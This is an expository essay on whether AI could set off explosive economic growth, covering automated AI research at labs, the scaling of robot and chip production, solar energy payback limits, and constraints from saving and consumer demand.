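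The capability estimate is less direct. It uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that AI completes half of the time. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and the paper attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. Each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. These figures give a return on capability of 3.45, well above the threshold. In simulations that varied all the inputs over plausible ranges, growth exploded 49 percent of the time, and efficiency was weaker than capability 80 percent of the time. The paper says the 49 percent is not a forecast, because the data are too poor to support one.

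The efficiency figure may also be too high if the stock of chips is fixed. One of its four sources is a study in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs to find which innovations had helped. Most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefits depend on computing scale. Without those changes, efficiency rose only 2.6-fold in 11 years, a rate of 0.09 a year. If that were the right measure, the return would be about 0.1 instead of 1.07.

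The model also leaves out the chips that researchers use for experiments. If we count compute as a research input, using Ho and Whitfill's weight, total research input grew at 1.15 a year and the return on efficiency falls to 0.8. The paper's result is stronger evidence that AI labour could become plentiful enough for an explosion than it is that experiments could keep up.

### What AI companies have measured

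AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes the company's use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. Until June, these agents worked fewer total hours than the people in OpenAI's research organisation. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

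The median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) put the median at $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over a working year. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Running AI researchers therefore also uses a lot of computing power, which a company with a fixed supply has to take from experiments or other uses.

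The November report also estimated that agents given tasks that would take a person two to four hours completed 46 percent of them without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

Researchers decide which tasks to hand over, so these figures don't mean that AI does 46 percent of OpenAI's research. Very little of what agents wrote between January and August was high-level planning. A person also had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

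Time spent waiting for experiments limits how much AI can speed up research by doing tasks faster. Suppose a project spends half its time on tasks and half waiting for experiments. If AI did 46 percent of the tasks instantly, the project would take 23 percent less time, so research would go 1.3 times as fast. If AI did all of them instantly, research would go only twice as fast.

The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker measure of research speed. Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, had written more than 80 percent of the code the company was adding to its systems as of May 2026, a figure Pouladian quotes in *the bottleneck migrates*. This shows that Anthropic has automated much of its programming, but not how much faster its models are improving.

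OpenAI's number of experiments per researcher, which comes closer to measuring research itself, reached a record in August. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so the agents may not have caused the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, and says that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic similarly expects the trend to lead eventually to AI that can develop its own successor, but only "given enough compute".

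An episode at OpenAI in August suggests that its researchers already had too few chips for all the experiments they wanted to run. The company restricted work on a model called Astra for security reasons, and the chips allotted to models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers offset about 85 percent of the drop by using more chips for other models, although that work may have been less valuable.

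In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop from figures like these. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. This is below the threshold, but it has been rising.

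Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation. Engineers' reports may overstate the gain if the engineers spend the time they save waiting for experiments. In a note for METR (2026), which tests AI systems, two of these economists consider several possible bottlenecks, including data, experiments and computing power. They don't find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

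### Telling the two paths apart

Chip supplies grew quickly throughout the period these data cover, so nobody has yet seen how automated research performs with a fixed number of chips. The most direct test would be to observe a company that stopped adding chips and staff for a year or two. If its software kept improving faster and faster, the acceleration would be self-sustaining. If progress slowed even though its AI researchers were becoming cheaper and more capable, a shortage of compute would be the likely reason.

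How companies divide their research chips between AI researchers and experiments could provide an earlier sign. As software becomes more efficient, AI researchers need less computing power. The share of chips used to run them should then grow if they substitute well for experiments (σ above one), and shrink if σ is below one. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish this breakdown, along with the growth of their software efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

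A company could also run a controlled trial, which would avoid the problems of Whitfill and Wu's historical data. It could give some teams many more AI agents but no extra compute for experiments, and give others more compute but no extra agents. If the added agents produced few useful results without more compute, software progress would depend on the supply of chips.

Generation times, meaning the time needed to train and test each new model, would help to show how long an acceleration could last, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests requiring leading companies to report them. If generation times stopped falling, growth might continue at a high rate but could not reach a singularity. Rising growth rates alone would not show that a singularity was coming, because AI that improved by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after could be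 on a path that never reaches one. Time horizons could also mislead, because they would become infinite if AI merely became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test.

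## How fast can robots, chips and power supply expand?

A takeoff would require more chips, robots and power plants, whether research or production drives it. Binder estimates that output could double in about a year with present techniques, but this applies to an economy that already has the right factories. Today's industries are far from that, and their starting points differ widely. Companies made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, while the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter more than doubles every year.

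### The fastest physical growth so far

*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* reports that China's electricity production grew by about 14.2 percent a year from 2004 to 2007, close to South Korea's record capital growth of 13.2 percent a year. At those rates, electricity production doubles in 5.2 years and capital in 5.6. An economy that doubled every year or two would have to build several times as fast, but unlike South Korea and China, it wouldn't need people to run each new factory.

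Output of individual products has grown much faster than whole economies. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, compares how fast output grew before and after a sudden rise in demand.

| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
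| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

In the cases considered most comparable to robots, the yearly multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Much of the wartime growth came from car factories that switched to military vehicles. A country can do this for a few products at a time, but it can't expand everything by taking factories and workers from something else. Building an industry from almost nothing took time even for a wartime government. American synthetic rubber production, for example, took four years to build up.

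New factories also take time. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for an urgent project in China, where 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although a company can convert an existing car factory in 6 to 10 months.

### How many robots could companies make by 2030?

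Averaged over five types of robot, production doubles about every three years. The average hides large differences.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

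If the trend in humanoid robot production continued until 2031, companies would make about 75 million humanoids that year. Denain and Rivière don't trust this projection. Production has only just started, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since few of the robots can do much useful work yet. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable because customers use them for inspection and security.

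Denain and Rivière also looked at which parts would run out first if demand for humanoids became almost unlimited. Most parts would not run out soon. For example, a million humanoids a year would need less than 0.1 percent of the cameras that factories already make. The exception is precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a fairly simple humanoid needs six, so present output is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. Output of another type, the cycloidal reducer, gives the same limit. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, but it assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid.

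A humanoid with dexterous hands would need more reducers. The current version of Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied that design, the number of reducers per robot could at least triple. But warehouse work doesn't require such hands. Reducers are also much easier to make than chips, because their tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres and they don't need a clean room. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to quadruple by 2030 on current plans and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

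Floor space is a smaller problem. They estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require factories with about 20 times the area of Tesla's Texas plant. About 40,000 builders could construct them, and 40,000 to 120,000 workers could run them. The estimate takes the robot maker Agility's target for its own factory and reduces it by 40 percent. The factory's actual output is at most a twelfth of that reduced figure. But car plants already make about as many vehicles per square metre as the estimate assumes for humanoids, so the target is not far-fetched.

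If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. In that scenario, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. The wartime comparisons alone had suggested 10 to 30 million.

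If each robot did the work of four people, as Binder assumes for machines that work almost around the clock, 10 million robots would replace 40 million workers. At a constant 10 million robots a year, replacing a billion manual workers would take 25 years, but if production doubled every year, it would take less than five. How fast production grows after 2030 therefore matters more than the exact number of robots made that year. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots helping to build robots, which could speed up production most. They also assume that ordinary human managers and engineers run the expansion.

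### Three stages of industrial growth

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought begin their analysis with robots that build robots. They expect an "industrial explosion" in three stages, though they acknowledge that industry might skip one.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch each task and advise them as they worked, while other AI systems reorganised whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold within a few years. They get this from a doubling in what each worker produces, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who move to manual jobs.

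A tenfold increase looks too high, because quadrupling effective labour wouldn't quadruple output from the same machines. With capital earning a third of income, output would rise 2.5-fold if the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (σ) is one, and twofold if it is one half. Better management could make machines as well as people more productive, and including that gain would bring the total increase to between sixfold and eightfold.

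The gain from management is also uncertain. Davidson and Hadshar compare average firms with the very best. Binder, in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses US data in which a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 percent more than an average one from the same inputs. He thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps, because the rest comes from factors such as location, pricing and data errors. That would add about 15 percent to output, and the first stage would then raise output two- or threefold. David Manheim thinks Davidson and Hadshar are too cautious, since the best workers may be many times better than average rather than twice as good.

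In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and factories can produce more factories without human labour. Many specialised machines would each make parts for other machines, and together they could reproduce the whole set, though no single robot would copy itself.

The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Small things are generally quicker to make. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar infer from these examples that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. They first called this an upper bound on the speed, but Davidson withdrew the phrase after a reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design. The estimate could also be too fast, because the organisms it is based on cannot build things such as power stations.

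Industry could get some of the benefit of small size without nanotechnology. One engineer, commenting on Binder's work, estimated that a machine shop able to copy itself would double in about five weeks if everything in it were a fifth of the normal size, though nobody has built such a shop. Most cutting and moving takes less time over shorter distances, but ovens and electric motors don't improve in the same way.

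### How fast would the first robot factories double?

The most recent doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how quickly that number could double if robots did all the work, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control them.

One method treats US manufacturing as a single factory. In 2022 it produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so it would take about two years to produce as much as its own capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar think that running day and night would roughly make up for construction delays and the cost of labour. Better management by AI could then cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. But this calculation leaves out the power plants and mines that factories depend on, which need far more capital for each dollar of output. Binder's input-output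 method includes them.

The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years, because fast growth requires new factories and leaves less time to recover their cost. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. They are right to put less weight on this method, because a robot's work is worth a human wage only while manual labour is scarce, and a robot explosion would end that scarcity.

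Their main text gives a final estimate of about a year for the doubling time, but the appendix ends with "a few years". Both methods also assume that the economy reinvests all its output. In a reply to readers of Forethought's essay, Davidson noted that people now reinvest only about 20 percent of output, and that each doubling would take five times as long at this rate.

### Why software would probably speed up first

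Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the software explosion. AI developers can train on vast numbers of documents and recordings of computer work, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. AI research also involves a narrower range of tasks than manual work and avoids the awkward surroundings robots have to operate in.

They also expect physical growth to be slower once it begins. AI software doubles in efficiency at least once a year, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. They guess that robot technology takes between one and four years to double. This range comes from Goldman Sachs, which had forecast that robot costs would fall by 15 to 20 percent a year and later reported that they had recently fallen by 40 percent a year.

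The delay between rounds matters more. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI at once, but it would need years to make millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

The feedback loop in physical industry is slower than the one in software, but it could be more dependable. In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry. One reason may be that, in the growth equations, automated factories can keep multiplying without new ideas, whereas a software explosion depends on the value of β, which is uncertain.

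### Costs that fall with experience

The growth of a robot economy would accelerate if robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this effect using Wright's law, which holds that costs fall by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. The price of solar panels, for example, fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of installed capacity, according to Scientific American's *AI’s Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution*. At that rate, halving the price took about three doublings.

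| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7% to 50% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24% to 50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Transistors on chips | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

The robot figure comes from an investment firm that didn't publish its data. The figures for chips and the whole economy are Bloom and colleagues' values of β, which describe research spending rather than the number of units produced. To use them here, Davidson and Hadshar assume that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does.

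If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost to halve after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling takes a year and this pattern continues, the doubling time falls to six months after one to five doublings, then to three months after another one to five.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time until a doubling takes one week | Growth by then |
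|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 52-fold |
| 3 | 4.8 years | 140,000-fold |
| 5 | 7.6 years | 380 million-fold |

Growth in this table is hyperbolic, so some limit has to stop it. Davidson and Hadshar think that limit is energy. They estimate that 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, so the number could grow a billionfold. Before it reaches the limit, the doubling time falls to a few hours in their middle estimate.

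But robots can't copy themselves without factories, mines and power plants, and the world already has so many of those that they have much less room to grow. Five percent of sunlight is only about 550 times Binder's figure of 18 terawatts for present world energy supply. If the whole industrial system grew 550-fold and its cost halved with every three doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to about six weeks. If the cost halved with every five doublings, the doubling time would fall to three and a half months. Davidson and Hadshar concede that equipment that improves more slowly than robots could hold back the rest.

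Some readers thought the projection too slow. One argued that a superintelligent AI would learn more from each robot it built, so costs should fall faster with each doubling of cumulative production. Davidson replied that if AI learned ten times as much from every robot, this would apply equally to the first million and the next million. Industry would reach each cost level with a tenth as many robots, but costs would still fall by the same percentage with each doubling. This is right if AI's advantage is constant, but if AI kept getting better at learning from experience, each doubling would cut costs by a larger percentage.

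Another reader proposed using engineered insects instead of metal robots. If the insects doubled every two days, they could in theory grow from one gram to the mass of 10 billion large robots in 100 days, and then merge into bigger bodies. Davidson knew of no case of metamorphosis combining many animals into one, and he pointed out that larger and more complex organisms consistently take longer to reproduce.

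### More AI chips and better AI chips

Computing power is already growing faster than Binder's automated economy would. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since, but the difference is too small to be sure of, and the figures did not yet include sales of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

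Total capacity, which includes chips sold in earlier years, tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. An older estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* is that capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes the surge of 2023, so it is a poor guide to the current pace.

These figures combine growth in the number of chips, which takes factories, materials and electricity, with improvements in each chip. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPU chips than in the quarter before, and the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The average chip was therefore about 21 percent more powerful, and the larger number of chips accounts for over two thirds of the growth. A single quarter at one supplier may not be typical.

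OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, so each watt supported about a third more computing every year. If the same held for the rest of the world, the 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales would come from 1.9 times as much hardware, measured by the electricity it draws, and a third more computing per watt.

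Better chips matter even more for running AI agents, because this depends on how fast a chip moves data as well as how fast it calculates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The supply of AI agents can therefore grow much faster than the supply of chips, at least while a new generation of chips is replacing an older one.

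Physical hardware that grows 1.9-fold a year doubles every 13 months, close to the pace of an automated economy. AI hardware can for a time grow faster than the chip industry as a whole, because its makers can use factory space, memory and packaging lines (where workers join processors to memory) that would otherwise serve phones and personal computers, much as tank makers took over car plants. Once AI takes most of that capacity, further growth needs new factories, and the industry may not be able to keep up the same rate. Processor production, memory production and packaging have to expand together, because a processor without memory is useless.

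After the two years it takes to build a chip factory, engineers have to adjust hundreds of steps until enough of the chips work. Binder includes this delay in his later estimates, with a limit on how much AI could shorten it.

Power and buildings have kept up so far. The highest power capacity of any AI data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In China, chips seem to be the tighter limit. The country has abundant energy, but Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

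### Old methods for an economy with cheap labour

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder again chooses among techniques that firms use now or have used in the past, this time assuming that labour is cheap and capital is scarce. He estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 percent of the wage.

An automated factory needs no offices, payroll staff or driver's cabs. Removing such things gives a growth rate of 0.88 a year with construction lags, which means doubling every nine and a half months. Binder trusts this change most. Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner would help too. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine would be a negligible part of the total for almost all of its useful life. Together with better management and a shift to methods that use more labour,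 shorter-lived equipment raises the growth rate to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year.

Old methods could also be worth reviving. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machines, so it now needs more capital for each unit of output. If labour were free, the maximum growth rate of the 1947 economy would be more than twice that of today's economy. For each of 97 comparable products, Binder let a computer choose the best recipe from five years between 1947 and 2017. With the other changes, growth reached 1.69 to 1.84 a year, a doubling time of about four and a half to five months. The result depends on matching goods across 70 years, which is much more reliable for aluminium than for machinery.

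Construction lags limit how much further this approach can go, because they take away more of the gain the faster the economy grows.

### How long solar power takes to repay its energy

Energy payback time is the time a power system needs to produce the energy that went into building it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it pays back in ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than

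growth rate ≤ 1 / energy payback time

even if everything else is free. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that today's large solar plants take about 1.6 years by this measure. Other studies, which count only the energy in the panels and related equipment, get about a year. In Binder's data no other industry comes close. Machine-tool makers, for example, would need only a month to produce the machine tools that go into doubling their own capacity.

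If we ignore construction lags, an economy that ran on today's solar panels could grow at a rate of at most 0.48 a year, compared with 1.15 for one that used today's mix of fuels.

The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum for the energy needed to make a kilogram of any metal. The best iron and aluminium plants already use at most about twice that minimum, so engineers can't reduce it much further, but they can use far less material. For example, most of the material in a solar panel is there to protect it outdoors for 25 years. If the power system doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only about a year.

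Binder's design is a plastic film with two very thin light-absorbing layers, which robots would unroll on the ground and staple down. The film weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Batteries made from iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium cables carry it 1,000 kilometres. The whole system takes about 900,000 joules to make for every watt it delivers. A watt is one joule per second, so the system delivers that much energy in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. Cables, converters and pylons account for nearly two thirds of the manufacturing energy, and the panels for about a sixth.

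The smelters and factories that make the system also take energy to build. At normal growth rates this hardly matters, because a smelter works for decades. In a fast-growing economy most smelters are new and haven't had time to repay their own cost. Binder adds this with a second term:

g × (10.4 + 154 × g) = 1

where g is the growth rate per day. The number 154 comes from multiplying the energy that each of 36 production steps adds, in days of payback, by the days its plant must run to repay its own energy. Aluminium smelting contributes the most. The solution is 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Without the second term it would be about 7.

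| Design | Energy payback | Doubling time with factories | Adding production and building delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Storage saves energy over long distances because a cable that carries a steady current can be thinner than one sized for the noon peak. Binder finds that the doubling time would stay between about ten days and a month even if materials waited up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain. If the factories needed as much capital as today's, the long-distance system with storage would double in 32 days, not counting any delays.

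### Which parts are unproven

Several components of this system don't exist in the form it needs. The light-absorbing layers are perovskites, crystals that are cheap to deposit but degrade in moisture. Laboratories have made small cells of the required type that are 28 percent efficient, but nobody makes them on a large scale. The design assumes that finished panels would be about 25 percent efficient and survive a year outdoors behind thin plastic. One battery catalyst has worked for hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. A simpler catalyst would waste somewhat more power.

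The estimates for the factories are less certain than those for the panels. Binder used an AI model, Claude, to design the lightest plant for each step and to estimate how long robots would take to build it. Most estimates were two to three weeks. The fastest-built car factories now take six months or more, and no one has built an aluminium smelter or a power electronics plant in three weeks.

Even if every plant took six months to build, the same equation would give a doubling time of about 33 days. But the economy would grow more than 40-fold in the time it took to build each plant, so builders would need to have many times more capacity under construction than in operation. There might be enough energy for that, but probably not enough robots, cranes and machine tools.

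Materials would also become a problem within months. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at or before 100 terawatts, which is two and a half doublings from today's energy supply. Iodine can be extracted from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible. Tin would run short before 1,000 terawatts. At 1,000 terawatts, solar panels would cover about a sixth of the world's land, and public opposition would surely arise well before then.

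Binder presents the design as a limit on energy supply, not a forecast for the economy. If other industries stayed as they are today, even free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would become the next bottleneck. At that rate the economy would double in five and a half months, ignoring construction lags, which is still far longer than two weeks. Much faster growth would require redesigning every other essential industry as drastically as solar power. Binder expects such redesigns to be possible in mining and smelting, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, whose long supply chains are much harder to work out from physics.

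## Will enough be saved, invested and bought?

The maximum growth rates for an automated economy, such as 0.59 a year with present production methods, assume that people reinvest everything they produce. But factory owners will want to spend some of their income. They will also want customers, and Moll and Imas list a lack of buyers as one thing that could prevent double-digit growth.

### How much people would choose to save

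Economists often use the Ramsey rule to work out how much a society would choose to save. The rule compares spending a dollar now with investing it. Investment earns a return, but people are impatient and would rather have things sooner. If they expect to be richer later, an extra dollar will also matter less to them then. The curvature of utility measures this second effect: it is the percentage by which an extra dollar loses value when consumption rises by 1 percent. People save until the return just makes up for both effects, which gives

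chosen growth = (return on capital − impatience) / curvature

If capital earns 5 percent a year, impatience is 2 percent and curvature is 1.5, the economy grows 2 percent a year, about as fast as today. In a fully automated economy, the return on capital equals the maximum growth rate, because that is how fast capital would grow if its owners spent nothing.

Binder uses this rule in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If plants run day and night, the feasible growth rate after allowing for construction lags is 0.59 a year. People choose a rate of 0.32, reinvesting a little over half of what they could, which lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.2 years. His results at all four levels of plant use fit an impatience of 0.1 a year and a curvature of 1.5.

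Estimates of the curvature range from about 1 to 2. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. An impatience of 0.1 is high, but Binder points out that people might save less if they feared a war or an AI catastrophe would destroy their savings. The table applies the rule to a feasible rate of 0.59, with doubling times in brackets.

| Impatience per year | Curvature 1 | Curvature 1.5 | Curvature 2 |
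|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.57 (1.2 years) | 0.38 (1.8 years) | 0.29 (2.4 years) |
| 0.1 | 0.49 (1.4 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) | 0.25 (2.8 years) |
| 0.3 | 0.29 (2.4 years) | 0.19 (3.6 years) | 0.15 (4.8 years) |

Growth would be far above today's rate in every case. People now reinvest only about 20 percent of output, but most income is wages, which workers largely spend. In the example with 2 percent growth, capital owners reinvest 40 percent of what their capital earns. If all income went to capital and owners behaved the same way, they would reinvest 40 percent of all output. But these estimates of curvature come from people who earn a few percent a year on their savings, and nobody knows how they would behave if they could earn 59 percent.

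### Saving during the transition

Binder doesn't trust any particular model of saving in an economy changing so quickly. A military race could raise saving, while attractive new products could lower it. He therefore tries fixed limits on the share of output that goes to investment during the transition from today's economy. He also doesn't let the consumption of any product fall below its present level.

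The table shows how many years energy production, his measure of the economy's size, takes to double and quadruple after full automation, with plants running day and night.

| Share of output invested | Doubles, no construction lags | Doubles, half-year lags | Reaches 4 times, half-year lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 8.5 |

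If there were no lags, energy production would double in less than six years even if people invested only 20 percent of output. Saving more than about 70 percent doesn't help further, because the machinery and metals industries are still too small to turn the extra saving into new plants.

Saving matters more later on. With half-year lags, the second doubling takes 1.9 years at the highest saving rates and 3.2 years at 30 percent. People who wanted to consume a lot would also have good reason to delay it, since consumption in economies that invest 60 to 80 percent overtakes that in low-saving economies within a few years.

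### Would competition push saving up?

Binder expects rivalry to raise saving above what the Ramsey rule implies, because the rule describes a single planner with no competitors. Suppose two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year by saving everything. If one does so and the other saves half, the first produces more than twice as much as the second after two years. In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder argues that this makes it hard for anyone to hold back.

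Thrifty owners would eventually own most of the capital, but it could take a while. If the owners of a tenth of all capital reinvested everything, and their capital grew at 0.59 a year while everyone else's grew at 0.32, they would own half of the total after eight years. If they started with 1 percent, it would take 17 years.

Rivalry also doesn't necessarily lead to more factories. Weapons don't make machines, so an arms race can use up output that would otherwise have gone into growth. Governments might agree on limits, or voters might want to enjoy some of their new wealth.

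Competition between firms can make investment less stable. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, models AI companies competing for a few dominant positions. Each invests to get ahead of the others, and together they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or about three times the efficient amount where demand responds less to price. In the model, larger booms end in deeper busts, and borrowing to invest early makes a bust more likely. On this account, competition could speed up a takeoff for several years and then interrupt it.

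### The shrinking consumer market

High saving also means consumers buy a smaller share of what the economy makes. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, another BIS paper, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) warns that this could deprive AI innovators of the revenue they need.

A box in BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes the mechanism using a task model with two kinds of household, one of which spends more of any extra income than the other. Automation moves income from workers, who spend it, to further investment in AI. Companies that foresee productive capacity growing while their market shrinks may decide that automating the next task won't be profitable. Productivity then stalls, even though the technology could still advance. BIS calls the long-run effects uncertain and presents several scenarios, so the stall is a possibility rather than a forecast.

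A fall in labour's share of income would reduce consumer sales unless output grew fast enough to make up for it. Suppose workers spend all of their income and owners spend 30 percent of theirs. If labour's share falls from 60 to 20 percent, consumption falls from 72 to 44 percent of output. Output then has to grow by 64 percent to keep consumer sales where they were. That would require growth of 5 percent a year if the shift took ten years, or 18 percent a year if it took three.

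So the problem disappears if output grows quickly enough to offset the falling consumption share, or if owners spend more as they get richer. The consumer market also falls behind only while the investment share is rising. In Binder's case with the Ramsey rule, people consume nearly half of output indefinitely, and consumer sales grow at 0.32 a year like everything else.

An estimate in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) suggests that owners spend little. Each extra dollar of AI profits that investors have built into share prices adds about 1.6 cents to consumer spending. That dollar is the value of the shares, not the income from them. If a dollar of shares earns five cents a year and the 1.6 cents is also yearly, owners spend about a third of their profits, much as in the example.

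Companies might keep automating even if their market was shrinking. Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, point out that a firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings on wages but bears only a small part of the lost sales. If a firm with 1 percent of the market cuts $100 of wages that workers would have spent, it loses about $1 of its own sales, and its competitors lose the rest. Every firm therefore automates more than is good for the firms as a group. In this model, too much automation weakens demand, whereas in the BIS model, firms stop automating because they expect weak demand.

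In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas concludes that the conditions for negative growth are probably too extreme to occur. Less extreme versions of those conditions could still push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. Spreading capital ownership more widely would help, since more of the profits would go to people who spend them. But Falk and Tsoukalas find that returning capital income to consumers doesn't remove the incentive to automate too much.

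### Can firms sell to other firms?

When Binder's estimates appeared on LessWrong, one reader asked who would buy a car every other day in an economy that doubled every month. Another replied that automated factories on an alien planet could keep expanding whether or not the local wildlife wanted their products. Arms races and projects to remake the world could also absorb any amount of output. The first reader didn't see these as a normal extension of today's economy.

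The reply is correct about what is physically possible. In the two-industry economy, the machine makers buy materials and the materials industry buys machines, so both can double repeatedly without selling anything to consumers. Investment is also spending, so it supports sales and profits as consumption does.

But a private firm expands because it expects a profit, and in this economy its profit depends on other firms' plans to expand. Orders for additional machines are proportional to the planned growth rate. If investors decide to expand at 16 percent a year instead of 32, these orders halve at once, even though the economy is still meant to grow quickly. Machine makers then have idle plants and less reason to invest. An economy that mostly builds factories is therefore more exposed to a loss of confidence than one that mostly serves consumers.

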